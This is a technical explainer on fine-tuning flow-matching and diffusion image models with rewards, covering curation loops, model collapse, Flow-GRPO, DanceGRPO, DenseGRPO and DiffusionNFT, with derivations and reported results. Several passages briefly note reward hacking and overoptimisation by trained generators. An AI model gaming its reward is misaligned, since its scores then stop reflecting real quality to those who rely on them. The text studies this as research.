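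Ferbach and colleagues' Lemma 2.2 gives a minimum for how much the average of $e^r$ rises in each round:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{N+1}}[e^{r}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{p_N}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_N}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. The reason is easiest to see with unlimited candidates, where one round changes the average of $w = e^r$ from $\mathbb{E}[w]$ to $\mathbb{E}[w^2]/\mathbb{E}[w]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \mathrm{Var}[w] + \mathbb{E}[w]^2$, the increase is exactly $\mathrm{Var}[w]/\mathbb{E}[w]$. In the lighthouse example, the variance starts at 0.287 and the average at 1.37, so the first round adds 0.21 to the average.

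The lemma links the gain in reward to the loss of variety. The loop raises the average only while some images score higher than others, and it removes those differences as it does so. The average of $e^r$ can't rise above $e^{r_*}$, so the gains over all rounds have a finite sum, and the variance must shrink to zero. At that point every image has the same score and selection has no further effect, though the images can still look different.

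Theorem 2.1 in the paper shows that if the starting model has a positive probability of reaching the top reward $r_*$, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to images with that reward. Because $H_N(x)$ depends on an image only through its reward, the probabilities of all top-scoring images grow by the same factor in each round. Their relative shares therefore stay the same, and the rest of the proof shows that their total probability goes to 1. Ferbach and colleagues used this result to design a small test with points from eight separate clusters. The reward was constant within a distance of 1 from the centre of one cluster and fell with distance beyond that, so that the model would collapse to a disc of points instead of a single point. As expected, the model stopped producing points from the other seven clusters.

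### The number of rounds as optimisation pressure

One round of exponential weighting makes the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, with $1/\tau$ as the weight of the divergence. After $N$ rounds, $N\tau$ takes the place of $\tau$, so $p_N$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \frac{1}{N\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $q$ is still the pre-trained model. Ferbach and colleagues point out the case $\tau = 1$: $N$ rounds of picking favourites from a large number of candidates are equivalent to training once with a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 1/N$. They call the connection surprising, because the loop contains neither an explicit reward nor an explicit penalty.

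The number of rounds is therefore a measure of how hard the loop optimises. Each round keeps the model close to the previous one, but the implied penalty for leaving the pre-trained model gets weaker. Doubling the number of rounds halves that penalty, so stopping early has the same effect as a stronger penalty. In the lighthouse example, the KL divergence from the starting distribution is 0.07 after one round, 1.41 after five and 2.18 after ten, approaching a limit of $\ln 10$, or 2.30. A developer who chooses a cautious $\tau$ and keeps it fixed can still end up with an extreme model by running the loop for many rounds.

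Ferbach and colleagues observed this loss of variety in a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10, whose training set contains 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, including planes, ships and frogs. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers used simulated choices to select 2,500 and retrained the model on those alone. The reward was five times the probability a classifier assigned to the class "plane". The average reward rose in every round, and the output collapsed to planes.

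The second experiment is more worrying because the reward did not target any class. It was proportional to the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, so an image classified as a plane received the same reward as one classified as a frog with equal confidence. But the classifier was more confident about some classes on average, and the class shares grew steadily more unequal over the ten rounds. Mixing real photographs into each round kept the shares roughly equal.

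These theorems are about models without prompts, but they also apply to text-to-image models if we consider each prompt separately. A collapsed model can still draw a cat for one prompt and a lighthouse for another, but its images for the same prompt no longer vary with the seed.

### When raters disagree

Real users don't share one reward function, and their disagreements might preserve variety. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds disagreement to Ferbach and colleagues' model. Each candidate's score becomes $r(x) + \epsilon(x)$, where $\epsilon(x)$ is a random deviation drawn independently for each candidate. It represents differences between raters and inconsistency within each rater.

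With unlimited candidates, the deviations average out into a single effective weight:

$$Q(x) = e^{r(x)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\epsilon(x)}\right]$$

The loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to the images with the highest $Q$. If people disagree equally about every image, the second factor is the same for every image, and the limit is the same as it would be without disagreement. If they disagree more about some images than others, different images can have the highest $Q$.

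Suppose everyone gives one picture a score of 1. Another picture averages only 0.8, but its scores vary between raters, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Since $\mathbb{E}[e^{\epsilon}] = e^{0.5}$ for this distribution, the divisive picture has $Q = e^{1.3} = 3.67$, while the first has $Q = e = 2.72$. The divisive picture therefore takes over, although people like it less on average. When there are many candidates, any one picture is rarely chosen, so a rater who dislikes it barely lowers its chances, while a rater who loves it raises them a lot. Zhao and colleagues prove this result only for an unlimited number of candidates. For a finite number, their convergence proof requires disagreement to have the same distribution for every picture.

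In either case variety still disappears, because independent deviations add up to a single score, and repeated selection keeps favouring the outputs that score highest on it. The outcome can be different if each choice is made entirely according to one taste. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) show in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that alternating between two conflicting rewards can lead to a stable mixture.

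Zhao and colleagues also prove that if the starting model produces some images that score just below the maximum, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can move the limit to a completely different set of images. For example, if two kinds of image have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, the loop ends with only the first kind. If the second kind's reward rises by 0.02, the loop ends with only the second. A reward that is accurate to within 0.02 would therefore not be enough to predict which kind survives. Small gaps take hundreds of rounds to matter, so a short run would end with a mixture either way.

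### Collapse without any reward

Models can also lose variety when they retrain on their own output with no scoring. By Theorem 2 this should not happen, because if $w(x) = 1$ for every image, then $p_N = q$ for every $N$. The loss comes entirely from errors that the theorem assumes do not occur.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, named this process model collapse. They list three sources of error: the finite number of samples, the limited range of distributions a network can represent, and imperfections in how it learns. The model loses rare cases in the early stage, and by the late stage its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

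Finite sampling is enough to cause collapse even without rewards. If each round trains on $M$ samples, a kind of image with a probability below $1/M$ will on average appear less than once. If it doesn't appear, a model that fits its samples exactly gives it zero probability, so it can never return. Eventually only one kind remains, and each kind's probability of being that one equals its starting share. Without rewards, the lighthouse model would end with only sketches 60% of the time and only oil paintings 10% of the time, whereas with rewards and enough samples it always ends with only oil paintings.

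Finite sampling also reduces variety much more slowly. With $M$ training samples, two images from the next model trace back to the same sample with probability $1/M$, so the chance that two images differ in kind falls by a fraction $1/M$ per round on average. With 2,500 samples, as in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment, that chance would take about 1,700 rounds to halve. Finite sampling therefore explains almost none of the collapse they saw in ten rounds.

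Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a continuation for every passage in the training set, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts better, rose from about 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the damage was minor. Later models produced more of the text that the original model considered most likely, along with some strange text that the original would never have produced. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so this was not quite a test of unselected output, and the loss of rare text was probably faster as a result.

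A reward-driven loop can also lose a rare, high-reward image to finite sampling before reweighting makes it common. Suppose the lighthouse model also makes a mosaic once in a million images, and mosaics have a reward of 2. By Theorem 2, mosaics should make up 62% of the output after 12 rounds. But a first batch of 10,000 images has only a 1% chance of containing one. If the model fits that batch exactly, mosaics are almost certainly gone after one round. ORW-CFM takes a single gradient step per batch, which changes the model only slightly, so mosaics can still appear in the next batch.

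## How is policy-gradient reinforcement learning applied to flow models?

Reward weighting uses only the finished image, while policy-gradient methods also use the small steps the model took from noise to that image. They treat each step as a decision, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to high-scoring images.

### Generation as a sequence of decisions

The approach began with diffusion models, the predecessors of flow-matching models. Like a flow model, a diffusion model turns noise into an image step by step, but its usual sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, so the next image is random. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image $x_t$. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image.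 The reward is zero until the last step, when it is the score of the finished image.

The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum over steps. The gradient of a probability also equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Together these two facts give the gradient of the average reward:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta} \mid x_t, c) \right]$$

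The average is over paths from the current model, so a program estimates it by generating some images and recording every step. It then raises the log-probability of each step in proportion to the final reward. This avoids computing the probability of the finished image. In a diffusion model, each step is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean the network predicts, so its probability is easy to calculate.

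Black and colleagues tested their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), on Stable Diffusion v1.4. With the same number of reward evaluations, it beat reward-weighted regression at making images easier to compress, making them harder to compress, and raising their predicted aesthetic score. To shrink image files, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained. Black and colleagues attribute DDPO's advantage to the fact that the weighted loss only approximates the log-likelihood. But by Theorem 1, a fully trained weighted model does reach its target distribution, so the gap may instead reflect how fast the two methods improve on a limited budget.

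In another experiment, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The original model never produced a successful image for the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have taught it nothing. It improved on this prompt when the training set included other animals and activities. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, although the reward was not designed to encourage this. Black and colleagues chose not to study overoptimisation.

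In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently developed the same scheme and added a KL penalty for departing from the pre-trained model. They could not compute the divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images, so they penalised the sum of the divergences at each step, which they proved is at least as large. Most of their runs used a single prompt, such as "A green colored rabbit", with ImageReward as the reward. Without the penalty, the rabbit model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. For "Four roses", also a whiskey brand, the original Stable Diffusion v1.5 tended to draw whiskey-related images, and training made it draw flowers. Training on 183 prompts at once raised the average ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58, while a separate aesthetic score barely changed (from 5.31 to 5.35).

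### Making a flow model's steps random

The standard sampler of a flow model has no random steps, so the gradient formula above can't be used with it. From a given $x_t$ the sampler can reach only one next point, and any change to the weights would normally shift that point slightly, making the recorded step impossible. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) describes this as the lack of a non-degenerate transition density. The lack of randomness also limits exploration. Different seeds give different images, but the sampler never produces two continuations of the same half-finished image, so training cannot compare them.

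Flow-GRPO replaces the deterministic sampler with a random one that has the same distribution of images at every time $t$. Adding noise alone would spread the distribution out. To cancel the spreading, the sampler must also push each point towards regions where points are denser, along the gradient of the log-density. In a flow-matching model the velocity already contains this gradient:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{t}, \qquad \hat\varepsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

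Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the blend. To see why, substitute $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\varepsilon$ and $v = \varepsilon - x_0$ into the second formula: the image cancels and only $\varepsilon$ remains. The new sampling step is

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\left(v_\theta(x_t,t,c) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\varepsilon\right) + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;z$$

where $z$ is fresh standard normal noise and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it enters. With $\sigma_t = 0$ this is the ordinary deterministic step. Otherwise, each step removes a little more of the estimated old noise and puts new noise in its place.

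Liu and colleagues use the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes under drift and random noise, to prove that the distributions match. Noise of size $\sigma_t$ adds the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2 \nabla^2 p_t$, and the extra drift cancels it. The match is exact only for infinitely small steps and a perfect velocity field. In practice, images from the two samplers looked equally good with 40 steps, but with 10 steps the random sampler produced visible colour drift and blurred details.

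Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a = 0.7$. With ten equal steps, the noise added to each entry has a standard deviation of 0.66 at $t = 0.9$, 0.22 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.07 at $t = 0.1$. The formula is infinite at $t = 1$, so the first step needs a finite substitute.

Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$, which is everything in the sampling formula except the last term. Its log-probability is

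$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-\Delta} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2 \Delta} + \text{constant}$$

Raising this log-probability moves the predicted mean towards the point where the random noise took the image. Training does this when the finished image scores well, so the model becomes more likely to move in that direction even when the noise doesn't push it there. If the image scores badly, training moves the mean away from that point.

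### The Flow-GRPO update

Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 for training language models. It uses group advantages instead of a critic, which saves memory.

Suppose the prompt is "a sign that says OPEN" and the text-rendering reward scores four images. The mean reward is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.370, so the advantages are:

| Text in the image | Reward | Advantage |
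|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 1.00 | +1.18 |
| OPEM | 0.75 | +0.51 |
| OPNE | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| Illegible | 0.00 | −1.52 |

All the steps that led to an image get the same advantage, so training makes every step that produced the correct sign more likely. The image of a sign reading OPNE has a slightly negative advantage in this group, but it would have a positive one in a group of illegible signs.

Generating images is expensive, so it pays to make several updates with each batch. After the first update, the current model is no longer the one that made the images. To correct for this, the method multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one:

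$$\rho = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-\Delta} \mid x_t, c)}$$

The correction becomes unreliable when the two models differ too much, so GRPO clips the ratio. Writing $A$ for the advantage and $\delta$ for the clipping width, training maximises the average over all images and steps of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\,A\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t$$

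With $\delta = 0.2$, the first term for the correct sign grows with $\rho$ until the step is 1.2 times as probable as before, then stays constant, so the gradient becomes zero. For the illegible sign, the gradient becomes zero once the step's probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value. If a step's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the clip has no effect and the full gradient pushes it back. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch can move the model, though it does not always work as intended in flow models.

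The last term is the penalty for leaving the reference model. Both models' steps are normal distributions with the same spread, so their divergence has a simple form. With Flow-GRPO's choice of $\sigma_t$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a} + \frac{a}{2}\right)^2 \frac{1-t}{t}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

This is the squared difference between the two velocities, multiplied by a factor that depends on time. The factor $(1-t)/t$ is 1/9 at $t = 0.9$ and 9 at $t = 0.1$. The same change in velocity is therefore penalised 81 times as heavily near the end of generation, where it affects fine detail, as near the beginning, where it affects layout.

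### Gains on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each reward, using 24 NVIDIA A800 graphics cards and updating only a small set of added weights. For the GenEval reward, they chose more prompts from the categories where the original model was weakest, with seven about position for every five about counting and three about assigning colours to two objects. For text rendering, they used 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts generated by GPT-4o.

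| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, all categories | 63% | 95% |
| GenEval, colours of two objects | 52% | 86% |
| Text rendering | 59% | 92% |
| GenEval, 20 object types absent from training | 64% | 90% |
| Counting five or six objects after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |

The text-rendering figure is the average reward, so it does not mean that 92% of the signs were entirely correct. The GenEval figures come from the same detector that supplied the reward, so they can't show whether the model learned to exploit its errors. *T2I-CompBench++*, a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, is a better check. There, the model trained on GenEval prompts improved on skills it had practised, from 0.285 to 0.545 on two-dimensional spatial relations and from 0.593 to 0.675 on numbers, but its texture score fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724. All these runs used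 the KL penalty, without which quality or variety suffered.

Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with fine-tuning on the best image of each group, reward-weighted regression, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse images. Flow-GRPO beat all of them, including their online versions. Reward-weighted regression didn't improve as training continued, which matches Black and colleagues' experiments but not the ORW-CFM results, where reward weighting raised scores substantially. The comparison is inconclusive because Liu and colleagues report a search over settings only for the strongest alternative, online preference optimisation.

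### Fewer steps and the right amount of noise

Generating training images takes much of the computing time, so Flow-GRPO generates each one in 10 steps instead of the usual 40. It still uses 40 steps for testing. For a group of 24 training images, this reduces the total from 960 steps to 240. In runs without the KL penalty, training was more than four times faster on all three tasks and reached the same final reward. Using five steps did not consistently save more time and sometimes slowed learning.

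Training on blurred images with drifting colours does not make the model's own images worse. The update depends only on which images in a group are better than others, and a reward function can often rank them correctly from rough versions. The network also learns a velocity for each point and time, so the sampler can take smaller steps after training.

The noise level $a$ matters more. In the text-rendering task, $a = 0.1$ gave so little exploration that the reward rose slowly. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it to 1.0 didn't help further. Even higher levels ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

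### DanceGRPO

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) published *DanceGRPO*, a similar method for images and video, in the same month as Flow-GRPO. They keep the noise level constant over the whole path. They also tried reducing it as the image forms and found no significant difference. Noise levels above 0.3 sometimes left visible noise in the trained model's images, while much lower levels slowed learning.

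DanceGRPO starts all samples for a prompt from the same noise. When each sample had its own starting noise, video training became unstable and led to reward hacking. With shared noise, the samples for a prompt differ in reward only because of the random steps, which are the decisions that training adjusts. The drawback is that these samples are all variations on one starting point.

DanceGRPO omits the KL penalty by default because Xue and colleagues saw little difference without it. They train on a random 60% of the steps to save time. The noisiest 30% of the steps contributed most to learning, but training on those alone gave worse results than training on all the steps.

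Xue and colleagues trained the video generator HunyuanVideo with VideoAlign, a model that scores videos, as the reward. They left out VideoAlign's score for matching the prompt because it was unstable. The motion-quality score rose from 1.37 to 3.85 and the visual-quality score from 4.51 to 7.03, but improvement was expected because training optimised these scores. More convincingly, human artists preferred the trained models' outputs in tests on 240 image prompts and 200 prompts for each of two video models.

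With several rewards, DanceGRPO computes a separate advantage for each and adds them, so that a reward with a large numerical scale doesn't dominate. Training FLUX.1-dev on a version of HPS alone raised its HPS score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered its GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. Training it on both HPS and CLIP raised its HPS score less, to 0.343, but also raised its GenEval score, to 0.687.

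### Which steps deserve the credit?

Both methods give every step of a path the same advantage. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) objects that the network gets the same signal for very different actions. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two paths for one prompt that both end with a reward of about 0.90. The estimated reward dips on one path at $t = 0.86$ and drops sharply on the other at $t = 0.71$. If 0.90 is above the group's average, training reinforces those bad steps along with the good ones.

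The basic policy gradient is still correct. A bad step leads to worse images on average, so its probability falls over enough samples. But the effects of all the other steps obscure the effect of any one step, so learning needs more images. Assigning credit more precisely should therefore mainly make training faster.

He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, measured how much each sampling step affects the reward. They generated images with a deterministic sampler, adding noise at only one step. Any difference in reward between two such images must come from that step. Across 200 prompts with 24 images each, the PickScore reward varied most when noise was added in the first few steps, and hardly at all when it was added near the end.

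TempFlow-GRPO uses these branches for training, so each step gets a reward that reflects only its own noise. Each group has four starting noises with six branches from each, and the method compares only branches with the same start. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and equal steps, the gradient's size contains the factor $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$, which is nine times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. The steps that matter least for the reward therefore have the most influence on the weight updates. TempFlow-GRPO removes this factor by multiplying each step's loss by its noise level, $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}$.

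TempFlow-GRPO reached 95% on GenEval in about 2,000 training steps, compared with about 5,600 for Flow-GRPO. The simple reweighting helped most, raising the score from 82% to 92% after 1,200 steps, while branching added about five points and comparing only branches with the same start added two. On PickScore, TempFlow-GRPO's final reward was only about 1.7% higher than Flow-GRPO's, but He and colleagues found that it trained much faster, including in computing time.

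*DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary random paths and estimates how much each step improved the outcome. At every point on the path, it finishes the image with the deterministic sampler and scores the result. The credit for a step is the score after it minus the score before it. If the scores along a short path are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, the three steps get credits of +0.2, −0.3 and +0.5, which add up to the total gain of 0.4. Flow-GRPO would give all three steps the same credit. DenseGRPO then compares each credit with those of other paths at the same step.

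These estimates also showed that, with the noise schedule set to $a = 0.7$, nearly every path lost reward at one of the last steps because the added noise was too strong. DenseGRPO sets a separate noise level for each step, raising it while gains and losses in reward are about equally common and lowering it otherwise.

Finishing the extra images takes a lot of compute. Twenty training steps took 19 GPU hours with full completions and 11 with a one-step guess at the finished image. But the one-step version did worse than Flow-GRPO, probably because reward models are meant to score finished images and the guesses are blurred. Savani and colleagues also use one-step estimates to assign credit to each step, yet they report faster learning and a higher final reward than Flow-GRPO. Only a direct comparison could show whether these conflicting results come from the estimates or from the rest of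 the training method.

DenseGRPO scored higher than Flow-GRPO on the rewards it trained on: 97% against 95% on GenEval, 95% against 92% on text rendering, and 24.64 against 23.31 on PickScore. Its results on other measures of quality were mixed. In the PickScore run, its ImageReward was higher than Flow-GRPO's (1.41 against 1.28), but its DeQA score for image quality was lower (4.06 against 4.22). In the GenEval run, its DeQA score was also lower (3.83 against 4.01), and its ImageReward was nearly the same. More precise credit assignment helps a model raise whatever score it trains on, even a flawed one, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge slight reward hacking on some tasks.

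## Can a flow model learn from rewards without step probabilities?

Flow-GRPO makes its sampler random so that each step has a probability, which the update can raise or lower. ORW-CFM's weighted loss needs no probabilities, but all its weights are positive, so even the worst image pulls the velocity slightly towards itself. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also trains on finished images with a flow-matching loss, but it pushes the velocity away from bad images.

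### Pulling towards good images and away from bad ones

Each round of DiffusionNFT has four stages.

1. A slowly updated copy of the model generates a group of images for each prompt.
2. The reward function scores the images, and a formula turns each score into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1.
3. The program blends each finished image with fresh noise at several times, as in pre-training.
4. The model takes gradient steps on the loss below, and the slow copy then moves part of the way towards it.

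The weight depends on how an image compares with its group:

$$w = \frac12 + \frac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{S},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $S$ sets the scale, for example the standard deviation of all rewards. The four "OPEN" signs from the Flow-GRPO example had rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. With $S = 0.5$, their weights are 0.94, 0.69, 0.44 and 0. Zheng and colleagues treat $w$ as the probability that an image belongs to a set of good images, and $1-w$ as the probability that it belongs to a set of bad ones.

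Write $u = \varepsilon - x_0$ for the target velocity and $v_{\text{old}}$ for the slow copy's velocity. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w\,\|v^{+} - u\|^2 + (1-w)\,\|v^{-} - u\|^2\,\right]$$

$$v^{+} = v_{\text{old}} + \kappa\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}), \qquad v^{-} = v_{\text{old}} - \kappa\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$$

The velocity $v^-$ is the mirror image of $v^+$ about $v_{\text{old}}$. Training $v^-$ to fit bad pictures pushes the real velocity in the opposite direction. The constant $\kappa$ controls how far the model should move.

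Expanding the squares gives a simpler description. The loss has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as ordinary regression towards a single target for each image:

$$v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2w-1}{\kappa}\,(u - v_{\text{old}})$$

When $\kappa = 1$, the target for the correct sign is 87.5% of the way from the old velocity to that image's own velocity. The target for the illegible sign is as far from the old velocity as that image's own velocity is, but in the opposite direction. An image of average quality has $w = 1/2$, so its target is the old velocity.

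### Why both directions should agree

Suppose one model had learned perfectly from the good pile and another from the bad pile, and call their velocities $v_{\text{good}}$ and $v_{\text{bad}}$. At a point $x_t$, let $\bar w$ be the average weight of the images that could lie behind it. The two piles together make up all the samples, so the old velocity is the mixture $\bar w\,v_{\text{good}} + (1-\bar w)\,v_{\text{bad}}$. Rearranging gives the first of Zheng and colleagues' two theorems:

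$$\bar w\,(v_{\text{good}} - v_{\text{old}}) = (1-\bar w)\,(v_{\text{old}} - v_{\text{bad}}) = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\,u \mid x_t)$$

The old velocity lies on the line between the good and bad velocities, so moving towards the good one is the same as moving away from the bad one. By the paper's second theorem, a network that minimises the loss perfectly reaches $v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{Cov}(w, u \mid x_t)$. This is the same covariance as for reward weighting with small $\tau$, with $w$ in place of the reward.

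In the earlier one-number example, the point $x_t = 0$ at $t = 0.5$ has two equally likely velocities, $-2$ (for the image $+1$) and $+2$ (for $-1$). If $+1$ has a weight of 0.75 and $-1$ a weight of 0.25, then $v_{\text{old}} = 0$, $v_{\text{good}} = -1$ and $v_{\text{bad}} = +1$. The covariance is $-0.5$. At $\kappa = 1$ the loss is lowest at a velocity of $-1$, which equals $v_{\text{good}}$. At $\kappa = 0.1$ it is lowest at $-10$, which no mixture of the two images could produce. Zheng and colleagues found that training was stable with $\kappa$ near 1, while $\kappa = 0.1$ raised the reward faster.

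### Speed compared with Flow-GRPO

DiffusionNFT works with any sampler and stores only finished images, whereas Flow-GRPO has to store every step of a random sampling path. The choice of sampler still affects quality, because the samples are the training data. Zheng and colleagues got better results from deterministic samplers than from random ones, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise.

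They also dropped classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in which the network predicts one velocity with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler extrapolates from the second past the first. Guidance makes images follow the prompt better but doubles the work per step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 63% on GenEval with guidance and only 24% without it. Zheng and colleagues started both methods from the unguided model and trained on one reward at a time, with these results:

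| Reward | Before | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 24% | 97% after 4,000 rounds | 98% after 1,000 |
| Text rendering | 12% | 96% after 1,000 | 97% after 150 |
| PickScore | 20.51 | 23.62 after 4,000 | 24.03 after 2,000 |

On four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient in computing time. In a separate run, DiffusionNFT trained a model in stages on five rewards together. The unguided model's score on ImageReward, which was not one of the five, rose from −0.58 to 1.49, above the 0.96 of the much larger FLUX.1-dev.

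Training without guidance may harm the model in ways that these scores don't measure. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares three guidance settings for an image model trained with a form of GRPO. With guidance in both sampling and training, the images eventually collapsed. With no guidance, the model gradually lost its range of styles and its knowledge of the world. Using guidance only to generate the training images avoided both problems, judging by the example images.

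Other researchers have built on DiffusionNFT. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends it to generators that predict an average velocity over a time interval, and *ReNFT* (2026) adapts DiffusionNFT's update to repair mode collapse.

### Why training can break down

When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative half of the loss, the reward collapsed almost at once, even though either half should be enough if both point in the same direction. Training also collapsed when the latest model, instead of a slowly updated copy, generated the samples. *DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both failures.

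The proof that the halves agree assumes that $v_{\text{old}}$ is the average of $u$ over the model's own samples, which we can call the implied velocity. We compute it by adding noise to the model's finished images and averaging $\varepsilon - x_0$ over all the image-noise pairs that pass through $x_t$. The implied velocity can differ from the velocity the sampler uses, because different velocity fields can produce the same images. For example, if the images formed a perfectly round cloud of points, adding a steady rotation to the velocity field would leave the finished cloud unchanged, but the implied velocity would contain no rotation.

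Let $e$ be the implied velocity minus the sampling velocity. Up to a constant factor, each part of the loss then pushes the model's velocity as follows when training starts from $v_\theta = v_{\text{old}}$:

| Part of the loss | Push on the velocity |
|---|---|
| Positive half | $\mathrm{Cov}(w,u \mid x_t) + \bar w\,e$ |
| Negative half | $\mathrm{Cov}(w,u \mid x_t) - (1-\bar w)\,e$ |
| Both | $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(w,u \mid x_t) + (2\bar w - 1)\,e$ |

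The terms in $e$ do not improve the reward. The positive half of the loss pulls the sampling velocity towards the implied one, and the negative half pushes it away. In the full loss, these terms cancel completely only where $\bar w = 1/2$. At $t = 1$ the point is pure noise and gives no information about the image, so $\bar w$ is 1/2 (if no rewards are clipped) and the unwanted push disappears. As the image emerges, points that lead to good images have a higher $\bar w$. If $\bar w = 0.8$, the halves contribute $0.8e$ and $-0.2e$, leaving $0.6e$.

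Wan and colleagues tested each half of the loss separately, and then the full loss, all without a slow copy. Each half collapsed. The full loss learned well at first but later collapsed too, after its gradient grew sharply. This fits their explanation, but the positive half doesn't fail in every setting. At $\kappa = 1$, the positive half is the ORW-CFM loss with weights between 0 and 1, and Fan and colleagues raised rewards on Stable Diffusion 3 with a loss of that kind.

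### What the slow copy does

After each round, the slow copy's weights become $\eta\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$. At $\eta = 0$ the copy is always the latest model, which Zheng and colleagues found fast but unstable. At $\eta = 0.9$ it moves a tenth of the way toward the latest model each round, which they found too slow. Their default raises $\eta$ from 0 to 0.5 over 500 rounds, but text rendering needed a maximum of 0.999.

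The copy could help in two ways. It supplies samples from a slightly older model, which change more gradually, and it also acts as an anchor. With $d = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$, the loss is, apart from a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-2\kappa\,(2w-1)\,\langle d,\; u - v_{\text{old}}\rangle + \kappa^2\|d\|^2\right]$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The last term pulls the model back towards the slow copy. If the copy is always the latest model, $d$ is zero at the start of every update and there is no pull.

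Wan and colleagues separated these explanations with two experiments. In the first, the slow copy still generated the samples, but they removed it as an anchor by replacing $v_{\text{old}}$ with the current velocity in the regression target. Training collapsed, so older samples alone were not enough to prevent this. In the second, they used no slow copy and updated the model once on each half of every batch. The pull was active by the second update because the model had moved away from its starting point. Training did not collapse during the experiment, but it was 15.2 times slower.

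The slowdown is surprising because, measured on the network's output, the pull in the second update was 9.4 times weaker than the push towards higher reward. But the pull's effect on the network's weights was 4.9 times larger. Wan and colleagues suggest that the pushes from different images mostly cancel out, while the pull is consistent and adds up.

This breakdown is a training instability and not overoptimisation: the reward itself crashes, so a developer can see the problem on the training curve.

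### One direction for each prompt

DiffusionART avoids the unwanted push by leaving $u$ out of the training target. For each prompt, it compares $K$ finished images and finds the direction in which they improve:

$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i - \bar r)\,(x_0^{(i)} - \bar x_0), \qquad G = \frac{C}{\mathrm{RMS}(C)}$$

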